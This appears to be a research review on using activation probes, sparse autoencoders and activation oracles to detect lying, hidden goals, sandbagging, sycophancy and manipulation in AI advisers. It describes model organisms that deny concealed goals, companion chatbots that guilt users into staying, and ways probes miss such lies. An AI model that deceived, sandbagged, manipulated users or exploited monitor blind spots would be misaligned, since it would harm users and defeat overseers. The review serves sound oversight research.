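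Role-play causes probes both to raise false alarms and to miss falsehoods. Natarajan and colleagues cite evidence that instruction-trained probes flag fiction and role-play that deceive nobody. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can still recognise falsehoods when a model is in character. They gave three models 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected the personas' false answers along with the correct answers the same models gave as ordinary assistants.

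On Llama 3.3 70B, the Goldowsky-Dill probe distinguished false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 86.2%. However, every false answer followed a persona prompt and every correct one followed a plain prompt, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting the prompt. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same persona prompt, the probe's AUROC fell to 43.8%. The AUROC of a newer probe from Cooney and colleagues fell from 90.1% to 32.8%.

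This is a failure only if a lie is any statement that contradicts what the default assistant believes, which is the definition von Klinski and colleagues use. A model playing a flat-earther may not be lying in any ordinary sense. The failure in another of their tests is harder to explain by the choice of definition. They asked for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer that broke the formatting rule, "(13)", with a wrong answer that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful, with AUROCs between 3% and 39%. The remaining probe did worse than chance on the ordinary role-play answers.

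The researchers then trained a new probe on examples that included orders to answer incorrectly, so that answering truthfully meant disobeying. It scored 97.6% when both kinds of answer followed the same persona prompt. It also passed the formatting test perfectly, as expected, since it was designed to do so. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4, the Cooney probe was almost perfect on the formatting test and two similar tests, but scored 17.1% with the shared persona prompt.

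### Why a truth probe can read backwards

Jayabahu gives a simpler explanation for an AUROC far below 50% than that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The explanation uses a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report the bit correctly to an ally and report the opposite to a rival.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on conversations with allies to read the true bit. In every one of those conversations, the true bit is also the answer the model is supposed to give. The training data therefore cannot settle which of the two the probe measures. In conversations with rivals the two are always opposite, so the same scores must satisfy

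$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1.$$

A probe that tracks the expected answer perfectly will score 0% as a truth probe, even if the truth is still plainly represented.

Jayabahu found almost exactly this in a Gemma model trained with rewards to deceive rivals. A probe trained on ally conversations scored 0.6% at reading the true bit in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds scored 100% on the same activations, so they still contained the information. However, the second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, no model deceived reliably enough to test this.

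A developer who trained a truth probe only on an adviser's honest conversations would face the same ambiguity. The adviser's true opinion would match the answer its operator wants in all of those conversations, so the developer would not know which one the probe tracks when they differ. The training data therefore also needs to include examples of the adviser lying.

### Different lies, different probes

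Even a probe trained on labelled lies may recognise only the kind of lie in its training data. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The choice of instruction pair, one honest and one deceptive, accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, far more than any other factor.

Across ten deception datasets, the Goldowsky-Dill instructions gave an average AUROC of 68.9%, but only 37.4% on a dataset from the MASK honesty test in which pressure leads a model to contradict facts it has learned. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the MASK score to 69.7%. The best single pair of instructions averaged 72.1% across the datasets, and choosing the best pair for each dataset gave 79.7%. The last figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each pair after seeing the results.

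By contrast, when they trained a probe on part of a dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored at least 99.3% on nine of the ten datasets. Moustafa and colleagues found a similar gap. Their ordinary linear probe averaged 47% on four sets of lies it had not been trained on, while probes trained on examples from each set averaged 93%. A probe can score highly within one dataset by using any regularity peculiar to that dataset, so high scores don't prove that it detects lying. The failure to transfer shows that whatever these probes detect is not common to all lies.

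Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors trained on simple lies can catch a model denying a hidden goal, which may be what matters most to an auditor. They used the 13 model organisms whose beliefs they had checked through the chain of thought. Their detectors included the Goldowsky-Dill probe and a classifier based on the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. They also built a new probe, Did-You-Lie, which reads the activation at the model's yes or no when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. To train this probe, they had each model say which country a city is in, with instructions to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep lying.

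The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of innocent cases left unflagged, so guessing gives 50%. When a prompt told ordinary models to lie, the three detectors had median scores of 81% to 85% and tended to do better on more capable models. On the organisms, the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell to 52%, the unrelated-questions detector to 50% and Did-You-Lie to 65%.

The thresholds caused part of the poor performance. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUROC of 75% on the organisms, so it usually ranked lies above honest answers, but the threshold that worked on ordinary text no longer separated them. Did-You-Lie's poor performance seems to come from the training that created the organisms. When the researchers took a model without that training and gave it the same secret about the user's gender in a prompt, the probe scored 85%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that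 such detectors might contribute to a wider audit but cannot support a confident claim about what a model believes.

### Training on 163,016 transcripts

Hollinsworth and colleagues responded with a far larger dataset, Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS). It contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, from ordinary chats to deception games and agents misreporting tool results. Each label depends only on whether the final reply contradicts the conversation or a well-known fact, so the same transcripts can train a probe for any competent model. The researchers estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

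About three-quarters of the transcripts end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?", to which the model replies yes or no. The first answer and the reply can each be honest or deceptive, which gives four combinations. After a lie, "yes" is another falsehood and "no" is an honest admission. This deals with several of the earlier problems, because an instruction to lie can now come before a reply labelled either honest or deceptive, so a probe that only detects the instruction will be wrong about half the time.

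The researchers use the follow-up question again when testing. They add "Did you respond truthfully?" to a transcript, insert each possible reply in turn, and subtract one probe score from the other:

$$\text{contrast} = s(\text{"Yes"}) - s(\text{"No"}).$$

Suppose the adviser has lied about the stock. The probe might score "yes" at 0.8 and "no" at 0.3, a contrast of 0.5. In an unusual conversation that raises the probe's score whatever the reply, the scores might be 0.90 and 0.85. The contrast is only 0.05, although a threshold on the first score alone would have raised an alarm.

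Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on FIBS. All of them read six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

- The *linear ensemble* fits a separate linear probe to one token at each layer and averages the results. For a model with 27 billion parameters, it has about 31,000.
- The *MLP ensemble* replaces each linear probe with a small neural network, which can respond to combinations of numbers that a weighted sum would miss.
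- The *EFC probe* (early-fusion covariance) joins the six layers together and summarises the tokens of the last question and reply by their average and by how their values vary together.
- The *axial probe* is a small transformer with about 7.6 million parameters. It compares activations across tokens and then across layers.

The probes' scores on a test of AI agents with secret side tasks kept improving with more training data, up to the full FIBS dataset. Variety mattered little with 15,000 transcripts or more, since changing the number of families then moved average AUROC by at most 1.5 percentage points. FIBS is also limited because most of its conversations are artificial, only 5.5% include written reasoning, and almost none come from the models under test.

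### Lies that leave no trace in the transcript

Nearly all the training labels can be checked against the text, but the researchers wanted to know whether the probes would also catch lies that can't be checked this way. They used three tests and excluded the model's written reasoning from the main results.

The first test used the exam questions in which a planted answer key leads a model to abandon its usual answer. The model was then asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. "Yes" would be false even if the key had genuinely changed the model's mind, because the model would have answered differently without it. On all but the two models with the fewest active parameters, the axial probe flagged 53% to 97% of the false replies and at most 7% of the honest ones. The linear and MLP ensembles caught at most 42% of the false replies. On those two models, the axial and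 EFC probes flagged 20% to 97% of honest replies, which would make them useless as alarms.

The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to make false statements. With the follow-up question, every probe had an AUROC of at least 98% on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. An AI judge scored each answer for falsehood, and the researchers kept only those with very high or very low scores. This dropped 81% to 92% of each model's answers and may have made the test easier. The honest answers also came from only two to 22 questions, depending on the model, so the probes might partly be distinguishing topics rather than honest answers from false ones.

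The third test, on hidden goals, used two model organisms that both denied having a particular goal, though only one was lying. A reader could not tell from the text which one. The axial probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies and wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

The two organisms have different weights, so a probe could have learned to tell them apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore also compared answers from the same organism, asking it about the goal it has and about goals it lacks. They did this for eight organisms, training a separate axial probe for each. Seven of the organisms came from Cooney and colleagues and one was their own. The last column of the table gives the AUROC when the conversation already contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

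| What the organism conceals | AUROC | Recall at 2% false positives | AUROC after an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering enterprise users to Bird Labs | 99.7% | 94% | 100% |
| An animal-welfare agenda | 93.5% | 50% | 97.7% |
| Flattering feedback for Anthropic researchers | 91.3% | 42% | 98.7% |
| Invented citations | 91.3% | 37% | 98.8% |
| Favouring itself in comparisons | 90.4% | 17% | 95.9% |
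| Assuming the user is male | 83.0% | 25% | 87.6% |
| Assuming the user is female | 80.6% | 48% | 92.7% |
| Doing badly at English maths questions | 62.6% | 5% | 92.7% |

AUROC is above 90% for only five of the eight organisms, and at a false-positive rate of 2%, the median probe caught only 40% of the lies. The organism that favours itself in comparisons has a higher AUROC than the one that assumes the user is female, yet the probe caught 17% of the first organism's lies and 48% of the second's. The organisms' own answers to the follow-up question were about as informative as the probe, which raises the question of whether reading activations is necessary.

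### The maths sandbagger

Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that wording may partly explain the poor result on the maths organism. Its reasoning tends to describe it as *trained* to underperform, while the other organisms' reasoning directly describes what they do or know. An activation oracle also performed worst on this organism, catching 6% of its lies. This supports the researchers' view that the organism may not hold the belief when asked about it without any lead-up.

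The detection rate may have improved to 92.7% after an example because the example made the model aware of its goal. The example may instead have made the denial easier to detect. Once the model has answered a maths question wrongly, its denial contradicts something in the conversation, and FIBS trains probes to detect contradictions of that kind. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

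### What changed since the earlier result

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared the axial probe directly with Did-You-Lie on the seven shared organisms, leaving the chain of thought in place and adding no follow-up question. The axial probe had a median AUROC of 94%, compared with 75% for Did-You-Lie. On the maths organism, though, the axial probe did slightly worse, at 70% against about 74%.

The two studies differed in several ways. Did-You-Lie was trained on each organism's answers about famous cities and read one layer at one token. The axial probe was trained on FIBS and read six layers across all of the last question and reply. The studies also used different honest answers for comparison, and the earlier figure is an average over two versions of the base model.

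To see how much the probe's architecture mattered, the researchers trained single-layer linear probes on FIBS. These reached medians of 74% to 86%, depending on the layer. Compared with the best layer, the more elaborate probe accounts for a little under half of the improvement, and the rest comes from the training data and the other differences, whose effects nobody has yet separated. Compared with the worst layer, the more elaborate probe accounts for all of it. Architecture mattered much less once the researchers added the follow-up question and removed the reasoning. The four kinds of probe then had median AUROCs between 89% and 91%.

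### A lie told by one persona and not by another

The Bird Labs organism, which has its hidden goal only when serving enterprise users, shows a limit that better training data may not remove. At a threshold with a 2% false-positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the organism's denials to enterprise users but only 2% of its denials to free users.

Hollinsworth and colleagues found that the model organism recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise users and in none of 159 answers to free users. Its denial to a free user is therefore accurate about how it will treat that user, though false about the model's behaviour overall. The probe responds to what the model represents in the current conversation, which may also explain why some probes tracked a flat-earther's beliefs.

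If the man complains about what the adviser told him, an overseer using a probe should therefore ask "Did you respond truthfully?" at the end of the man's own conversation, where the persona that gave the advice is more likely to be active. Before release there is no complaint to start from, and Hollinsworth and colleagues say that ambitious audits at that stage will have to wait for a better understanding of personas.

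## Detecting manipulation that contains no lie

Even a perfect lie detector would not flag the adviser who keeps reminding the man that his discount ends tonight, because the discount does end tonight. It also would not flag the remark about vibration if some owners had complained. Hollinsworth and colleagues excluded cases like these when they built their probes.

Flattery and emotional pressure often contain no claim that could be false. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or partners, reply when a user says goodbye. On five of the six apps, two raters found emotional manipulation in an average of 37.4% of replies, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic, used in about a third of cases, was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. A question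 like "You're going already?" can't be a lie, but it may keep a lonely person in the chat for another hour.

### Leaving things out

Omission is the closest of these behaviours to lying, and a few researchers have trained probes to detect it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that contained a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to withhold the fact or invent another, while others only gave it an incentive to do so. A probe trained on the uninstructed cases detected 77% of new uninstructed omissions and about 93% of fabrications. A probe trained on the instructed cases detected only 39% of the uninstructed omissions. Telling a model to omit facts is therefore a poor way to collect training examples, although it is the easiest.

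The labels are also less certain than labels for lies. Luikham's AI judge sometimes marked a reply as an omission because the reply didn't repeat every detail of the fact, even when it gave the user everything they needed. Any adviser leaves out most of what they know, so labeling omissions requires someone to decide what the user needed to hear. Luikham had planned to study distortion as well, but struggled to get the model to distort facts without instructing it to.

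*AgentDecept* combined its probe for false reports with probes for concealment and equivocation. At a threshold that flagged 2% of innocent turns, the combined detector caught 36% of the runs with any of the three behaviours, compared with 57% for false reports alone. False reports made up most of the wider group, so the result is weak evidence of how well a probe can detect concealment alone.

### Probes for persuasion

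Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, describe their work as the first use of probes to study persuasion. They trained linear probes on activations from Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, to estimate three things about a conversation:

- whether the persuader has won the other person over;
- whether the persuader is appealing to logic, emotion or credibility;
- how the other person scores on each of the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

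GPT-4o wrote the training dialogues between a persuader and a listener, about 100 for each category. The researchers then tested the probes on two other collections. DailyPersuasion contains conversations between AI agents, typically ten turns long. In PersuasionForGood, one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity, over an average of 20 turns. Most of the attempts in both collections succeed, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write additional failed ones. Llama only read these conversations, so the probes measure what a model represents when it follows someone else's persuasion, which may differ from what it represents when it is the persuader.

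On DailyPersuasion, the main outcome probe classified 95% of whole conversations correctly, but persuasion succeeded in most of them, and a cruder probe that leaned heavily towards predicting success scored 97%. Results on the listener's individual turns are better evidence, because the main probe classified 91% of them correctly and the cruder one only 68%. On a balanced set of conversations, the main probe's AUROC reached 100% by the second-last turn.

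On the charity conversations, the probe worked best at turns 8, 10 and 12, when people tended to say whether they would donate, and got worse toward the end. In one failed attempt at persuasion, its estimate of success dropped sharply when the listener said they chose their own charities. The estimate rose again at "Have a nice day!", so the probe seems to respond partly to friendliness.

Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the probes with two models prompted for an answer, the same Llama model and GPT-4.1 Nano. On persuasion outcomes, the probe and the prompted Llama had nearly the same peak accuracy. On most turns, the probe's estimates of strategy were closer to GPT-4.1 Nano's than the prompted Llama's were. This is weak evidence of accuracy because strategy labels are unreliable. The agreement score between GPT-4's labels and a human annotator's was only 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement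 and 1 is perfect agreement. On personality, no method was best overall. The probes did slightly better than the alternatives on extraversion and worse on conscientiousness and agreeableness.

The probes were much faster than prompting, especially for tracking a conversation token by token, because prompting requires a new run of the model for every question. However, the timings assume the activations are already available, which is realistic for a company monitoring its own adviser. An outside auditor with only the transcript would first have to run it through another model, as the researchers did.

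These probes could help an overseer find the turn in a long conversation at which the man gave up on machine B, but not determine whether the adviser had manipulated him. If a doctor persuaded a reluctant patient to take a medicine they needed, the probes might detect a successful appeal to credibility and an agreeable listener. They might give exactly the same output for a quack selling a useless remedy. None of the training labels covered what the persuader wanted or was hiding, and Jaipersaud and colleagues mention manipulation only as a subject for future probes.

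Low estimated agreeableness or high neuroticism at turns 3 to 5 identified many of the people who would refuse to donate, with few false alarms. The opposite traits were poor at identifying the people who would agree, so the personality results don't show that a model can find people who are easy to influence.

A related paper, *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026), traces persuasion to a few attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens. But it studies models that change their answers when someone else persuades them, so it provides little evidence about a model's aims towards its user.

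### What a model assumes about its user

Part of the charge against the adviser is that it represented the man's state of mind or one of his weaknesses. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) developed probes for something similar. Sycophancy is excessive agreement or flattery, often at the expense of the truth. Cheng and colleagues suspected that models are sycophantic partly because they assume people want comfort.

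The researchers first had several models score the user behind each of thousands of messages from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, including whether the user wanted emotional support, wanted validation, or was right. They then trained linear probes to predict these scores from two Llama models' activations on the same messages. On the larger, 70-billion-parameter model, the probes distinguished high scores from low ones with an average AUROC of 81% to 85%, depending on which model had supplied the scores. Emotional support was the easiest dimension to predict. Its probes accounted for an average of 91% of the variation in scores, compared with 64% across all nine dimensions.

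To test whether these representations affect what the model writes, the researchers steered it with each probe's direction, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$ between −4 and 4, where positive values strengthen the assumption and negative values weaken it. An AI judge then scored how validating the replies were on a five-point scale. Strengthening assumptions such as "this user wants emotional support" made the replies more validating, and weakening them made the replies less so. Scores changed very consistently with $\alpha$, with rank correlations above 0.89 for all but three probes.

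However, steering did little to stop models agreeing with factual errors. Using it to strengthen the assumption that a user wanted objectivity made the replies more evasive, which the researchers hadn't expected.

Cheng and colleagues also trained probes on sycophancy itself and used them for steering. This reduced sycophancy by a similar amount but damaged the replies far more, cutting a standard quality score by more than half at worst, compared with about 10% for the assumption probes. They take this as evidence that the assumptions help to cause the sycophancy, but acknowledge that a probe's direction may capture a feature of the language that merely accompanies the assumption.

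The same method could support a charge of manipulation. Suppose an overseer had a probe for "this customer decides badly when hurried", and it scored high just before the adviser mentioned tonight's deadline. If the adviser no longer mentioned the deadline once that representation was weakened, the overseer would have evidence that the adviser had noticed the customer's weakness and that the reminder depended on it. None of the nine dimensions describes such a weakness. The closest is the need for emotional support, which would be relevant to a companion app that exploits loneliness.

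Even a successful steering test would not rule out an innocent explanation, since a considerate adviser would also respond to the man's anxiety. Cheng and colleagues offer such an explanation for the sycophancy they studied. They showed people messages that hinted at a wish for validation. When participants imagined one person writing to another, they expected the writer to want reassurance or empathy 94% of the time. When they imagined sending the message to an AI, the figure was 58%. A model that has learned from conversations between people may therefore overestimate how much comfort its users want, without any aim to exploit them.

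The researchers also asked models directly, without using probes, to score the users in eight real conversations. Each conversation was more than 500 turns long, and the users had suffered severe psychological harm from delusions that a chatbot encouraged. GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores for needs such as support and companionship as the conversations went on, whereas Llama's scores fell. The rise might mean that the models increasingly misread the users, or that the users really became more needy.

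### Is sycophancy one thing inside a model?

An auditor probing for sycophancy needs to know whether one probe is enough. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared two kinds. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a user's false claim but gives in when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's opinion as its own. A lie detector might catch factual sycophancy, because the model contradicts what it has just said, but opinion sycophancy may contain no factual claim to check.

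The researchers trained probes on each kind and tested them on both. The table gives the AUROC for two models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 98% | 91% |
| Factual | Opinion | 91% | 61% |
| Opinion | Opinion | 93% | 92% |
| Opinion | Factual | 87% | 70% |
| Both | Factual | 98% | 92% |
| Both | Opinion | 95% | 92% |

Gemma seems to represent opinion and factual sycophancy in much the same way, while Llama represents them more separately. The steering results were consistent with this. Llama's rate of opinion sycophancy varied by 59 percentage points when the researchers steered with a direction derived from opinion examples, but by only 19 points with one derived from factual examples. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result from one model applies to another. The probe trained on both kinds did well on both models,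 so a practical solution may be to collect examples of every kind of sycophancy that matters, though this doesn't help with kinds that nobody has thought to include. Baez and colleagues also warn that subtle differences between their sets of examples may have affected the results.

A sycophancy probe must also distinguish flattery from honest agreement, which can use the same words. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, therefore included cases where the user was right as 29% of their non-sycophantic training examples. A probe that detected only agreement would have misclassified these cases. Bajwa and Poesio also found that the best direction for detecting a behaviour often isn't the best for steering it. For deception, logistic regression, the standard way to fit a linear probe, gave a better direction for detection,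 while subtracting the average honest activation from the average deceptive one gave a better direction for steering. The reverse was true for sycophancy.

### Steering away from sycophancy

Attempts to remove sycophancy can also confuse flattery with honest agreement. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) presented Llama 3 8B with opposite opinions on the same topic. On some topics the model agreed with both, siding with a user who preferred cats and with another who preferred dogs. On others it had a stable view. It agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and usually disagreed with the reverse, though the first result alone would have looked like flattery. An overseer could try this on the shopping adviser without using any activations, by having the customer favour machine A in one conversation and B in another.

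Buchan then built a steering direction from the difference between activations that preceded disagreement and those that preceded agreement. Steering with it cut agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89%, from a starting rate of 93%. It also reduced agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, which a test of only the sycophantic topics would have missed. Agreement with true statements fell by 14%, from a starting rate of 96%. When the prompt no longer asked the model to talk like a friend, even weaker steering lowered it from 100% to 70%.

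The model's activations for flattering agreement and for truthful agreement lay in largely different regions, so it was possible to tell them apart, but the steering direction overlapped with both about equally. Buchan tested one simple method, mainly on one small model, and a more selective intervention might work better. Still, if suppressing a "push the customer towards A" direction removes the remark about vibration, the overseer should not treat this as evidence of manipulation without checking whether the suppression also removes warnings an honest adviser would give.

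### Labelling tactics and labelling aims

Training a probe for manipulation requires labelled examples. For *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B write both sides of conversations between a chatbot and a user, on topics including shopping, personal advice and public policy. Depending on the prompt, the chatbot had to use one of seven manipulative tactics, be persuasive, or just be helpful. In one prompt, an airport assistant had to make a family feel guilty for not buying a fast pass. Other tactics included fear enhancement, which intensifies a person's fear of what will happen if they don't comply, and negging, which makes them feel bad about themselves and offers compliance as the remedy.

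Human annotators then rated how far they agreed that each tactic was present. They found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations where the chatbot had been told to be manipulative. Chatbots told only to be persuasive also often used gaslighting, guilt-tripping and fear. Annotators often disagreed about which conversations contained gaslighting or guilt-tripping, so those labels are less reliable.

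AI models that read only the text did fairly well at spotting manipulation in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 96% of the conversations that annotators had labelled manipulative, and 87% of its flags were correct. Averaged over the general label and the seven tactics, those figures fell to 68% and 60%. Contro and colleagues consider this too unreliable for real oversight, where manipulation would be rarer and there would be many false alarms.

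A companion dataset is closer to the washing-machine case. According to Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* page, it contains 630 simulated conversations, and GPT-4 classified product recommendations in them as solicited or unsolicited with 86% accuracy. The man asked for a recommendation, so that distinction would not help him.

All these labels describe the text. A doctor who warns a diabetic about skipping insulin describes a frightening outcome to change the patient's behaviour, and an annotator might reasonably mark this as fear enhancement. The mild remark about vibration would probably get no label. A probe trained on the annotators' labels would therefore learn to recognise manipulative-sounding language, which a text classifier can already do. To detect an aim, the probe would need to be trained on pairs of conversations with similar wording but different aims.

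Other large studies of manipulation also start from observable evidence outside the model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google, measures manipulative cues in conversations and their effects on people. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) sorts "hidden intentions" into ten categories, but defines those intentions as patterns in a model's output.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) provides better material for labelling aims. In its manipulative conversations, the system prompt gives the chatbot a hidden incentive. On each turn, the chatbot sees three randomly chosen tactics and can use one or none. Some turns may therefore have a manipulative aim but no manipulative tactic, and researchers could use these to train a probe on the aim alone. But because the incentive is written in the prompt, the probe might learn to detect the instruction rather than the aim, as Kumar's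 probes did with orders to lie.

### Probes for manipulative intent

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a probe trained directly on manipulative intent. Researchers have found a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" in a frontier model, but it came from a sparse autoencoder, which is trained without labelled examples of manipulation.

Two existing kinds of probe have similar names but measure other things. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models. The intent here is that of the user who wrote the prompt. A man asking for a washing machine has no harmful intent, even if the adviser is planning to manipulate him.

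*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) comes closer, because its intent probe concerns the model's own behaviour. The researchers trained the probe using yes-or-no questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" and applied it to the last token of the prompt, before the model began its reply. In the middle layers of a Mistral model, it flagged 96% of cases from a knowingly deceptive version. It flagged only 21% from a version that regarded its hostile behaviour as justified, fewer than the 33% from the ordinary model. Such a probe might also miss an adviser that had come to believe every customer is better off with machine A.

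The AI Liar dataset, on which Bajwa and Poesio tested their deception probes, is a model for the kind of dataset a manipulation probe would need. It contains 27 pairs of conversations. Within each pair, the user's question and the assistant's answer are identical, and only the background information in the system prompt makes one answer honest and the other deceptive. In a version for manipulation, two advisers could make the same remark about vibration, but only the first would earn a commission. The dataset's creators would still have to show that the commission influenced the first adviser's wording.

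## Turning a model's activations into words a judge can read

A probe gives the overseer a number for one property that its designers chose in advance. If a deception probe scored the adviser's remark about vibration at 0.9, the overseer would still not know what the adviser was hiding or what it was trying to get the man to do. Researchers have built several tools that come closer to an explanation by turning activations into words. But the more readable a tool's output is, the harder it generally is to tell how much of it came from the activation.

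### Splitting an activation into features

To rebuild an activation $h$, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) calculates a strength $f_i$ for each of its learned directions $d_i$, sets nearly all the strengths to zero, and adds up what remains:

$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, the constant and the rule for calculating strengths until $\hat{h}$ is as close as possible to $h$ across a huge number of activations.

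Suppose each activation had only two numbers and the autoencoder had learned three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with $b$ at zero. It could rebuild the activation (0.9, 1.2) exactly from the first two directions, at strengths 0.9 and 1.2, or from the third alone, at strength 1.5. The limit on how many directions it may use favours the third, and researchers hope that a direction used alone will match one concept.

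*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* directly limits how many features represent each activation by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest ones. Its largest autoencoder learned 16 million features from GPT-4's activations on 40 billion tokens.

To label a feature, researchers search a large collection of text for the passages that activate it most strongly. If those passages include a car dealer's pay scheme and an estate agent's fee schedule, the label might be "sales commission". An overseer could then see that "sales commission" was active while the adviser was writing about vibration.

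### Where feature labels go wrong

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) may have no feature for the concept that matters, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe such gaps as unpredictable. In one of their audits, an SAE trained on general text had a feature for a model's odd habit of putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive behind it. An SAE might similarly have features for washing machines, noise and discounts, but none for discouraging a customer from buying a rival product.

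People can also dispute the label. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers lost confidence in labels that had at first seemed clear. A feature they took to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Teams that decomposed the same model also got different features. If the prosecution's autoencoder produces a feature labelled "sales commission" and the defence's produces one labelled "household budgets", the judge has no obvious way to choose between them.

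One problem is that a label depends on which passages the researchers searched. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write text that activates a given direction. For about 30% of the SAE features they tested, a batch of eight such texts activated the feature more strongly than anything in the corpus. Yet an AI model described the features less well when given these texts than when given ordinary corpus passages.

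A feature can also be active because the model is reading about something rather than doing it. The *AgentDecept* probe, for instance, picked up false reports in a model that had only read them. A "manipulation" feature probably gets its name from novels, news reports and advice columns about manipulative people, so it might also be active when the man complains about a pushy salesman or an honest adviser warns him about a fake discount. Before treating such a feature as evidence of manipulation, an overseer should check whether it is equally active when an honest adviser discusses the same subject.

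Overseers may not need an autoencoder to find features. *I Can See Everything* discusses work by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who disputes the hypothesis that models scatter each concept across many neurons. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. Some researchers at AI companies considered this historic, while many interpretability specialists thought it merely fine. If Cammarata is right, overseers could label neurons directly, without having to agree on an autoencoder. They would still have to label each neuron from examples, and a neuron that responds to talk of manipulation would raise the same question as a feature that does.

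### Asking an activation oracle

With SAE features, an overseer gets a list of active concepts and has to guess how they fit together. "Commission", "vibration" and "small flat" could all be active even in an honest adviser that has noticed a conflict of interest and is trying to be fair. With an activation oracle, the overseer can ask how the concepts are related.

The oracle is itself a language model. Researchers insert an activation from the target model into the oracle's input, in place of a word, and follow it with a question in ordinary language. They train the oracle on questions whose answers they already know. For example, they tell a model to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, take activations from later in that conversation, and train the oracle to say how the assistant is engaging the user. They often also train it on a simpler task, reproducing the words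 that came just before the activation.

A standard test uses the game Taboo. Researchers train a target model to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then ask the oracle for the word. According to MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026), a research newsletter, the original oracles recovered 21% of the secret words, compared with 4% for the best rival interpretability method. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* reports that the oracles can also uncover misalignment introduced by training, and that they improve as their own training data becomes larger and more varied.

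This method would appeal to an overseer who wants to know whether a model has an objective that it would not admit to if asked, or whether it treats a user differently once it has inferred something about who they are. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, wants an AI assistant to be able to answer both questions, and both apply directly to the shopping adviser. The essay sets out the plans of a team at Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Transluce's *Research* page lists a report called *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, dated 20 August 2026, which applies the method to models of the size that companies now deploy.

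### When the question supplies the answer

An oracle's answer depends on the wording of the question as well as the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question moved scores by about 10% in either direction. In a test of why a model had deliberately underperformed, one version of the question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and another was whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern. The second version includes a motive that the oracle can simply agree with. The same could happen when an overseer asks, "Did the adviser mention vibration to earn its commission?"

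The problem with open questions is that the oracle may make up an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, their oracle confidently answered that users choose the string "C4YOURSELF" because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the conversation. They found such errors harder to recognise than those of tools that work without a question, because an oracle's false answers are shaped by the question and so sound responsive. They had trained their oracles on a single, narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

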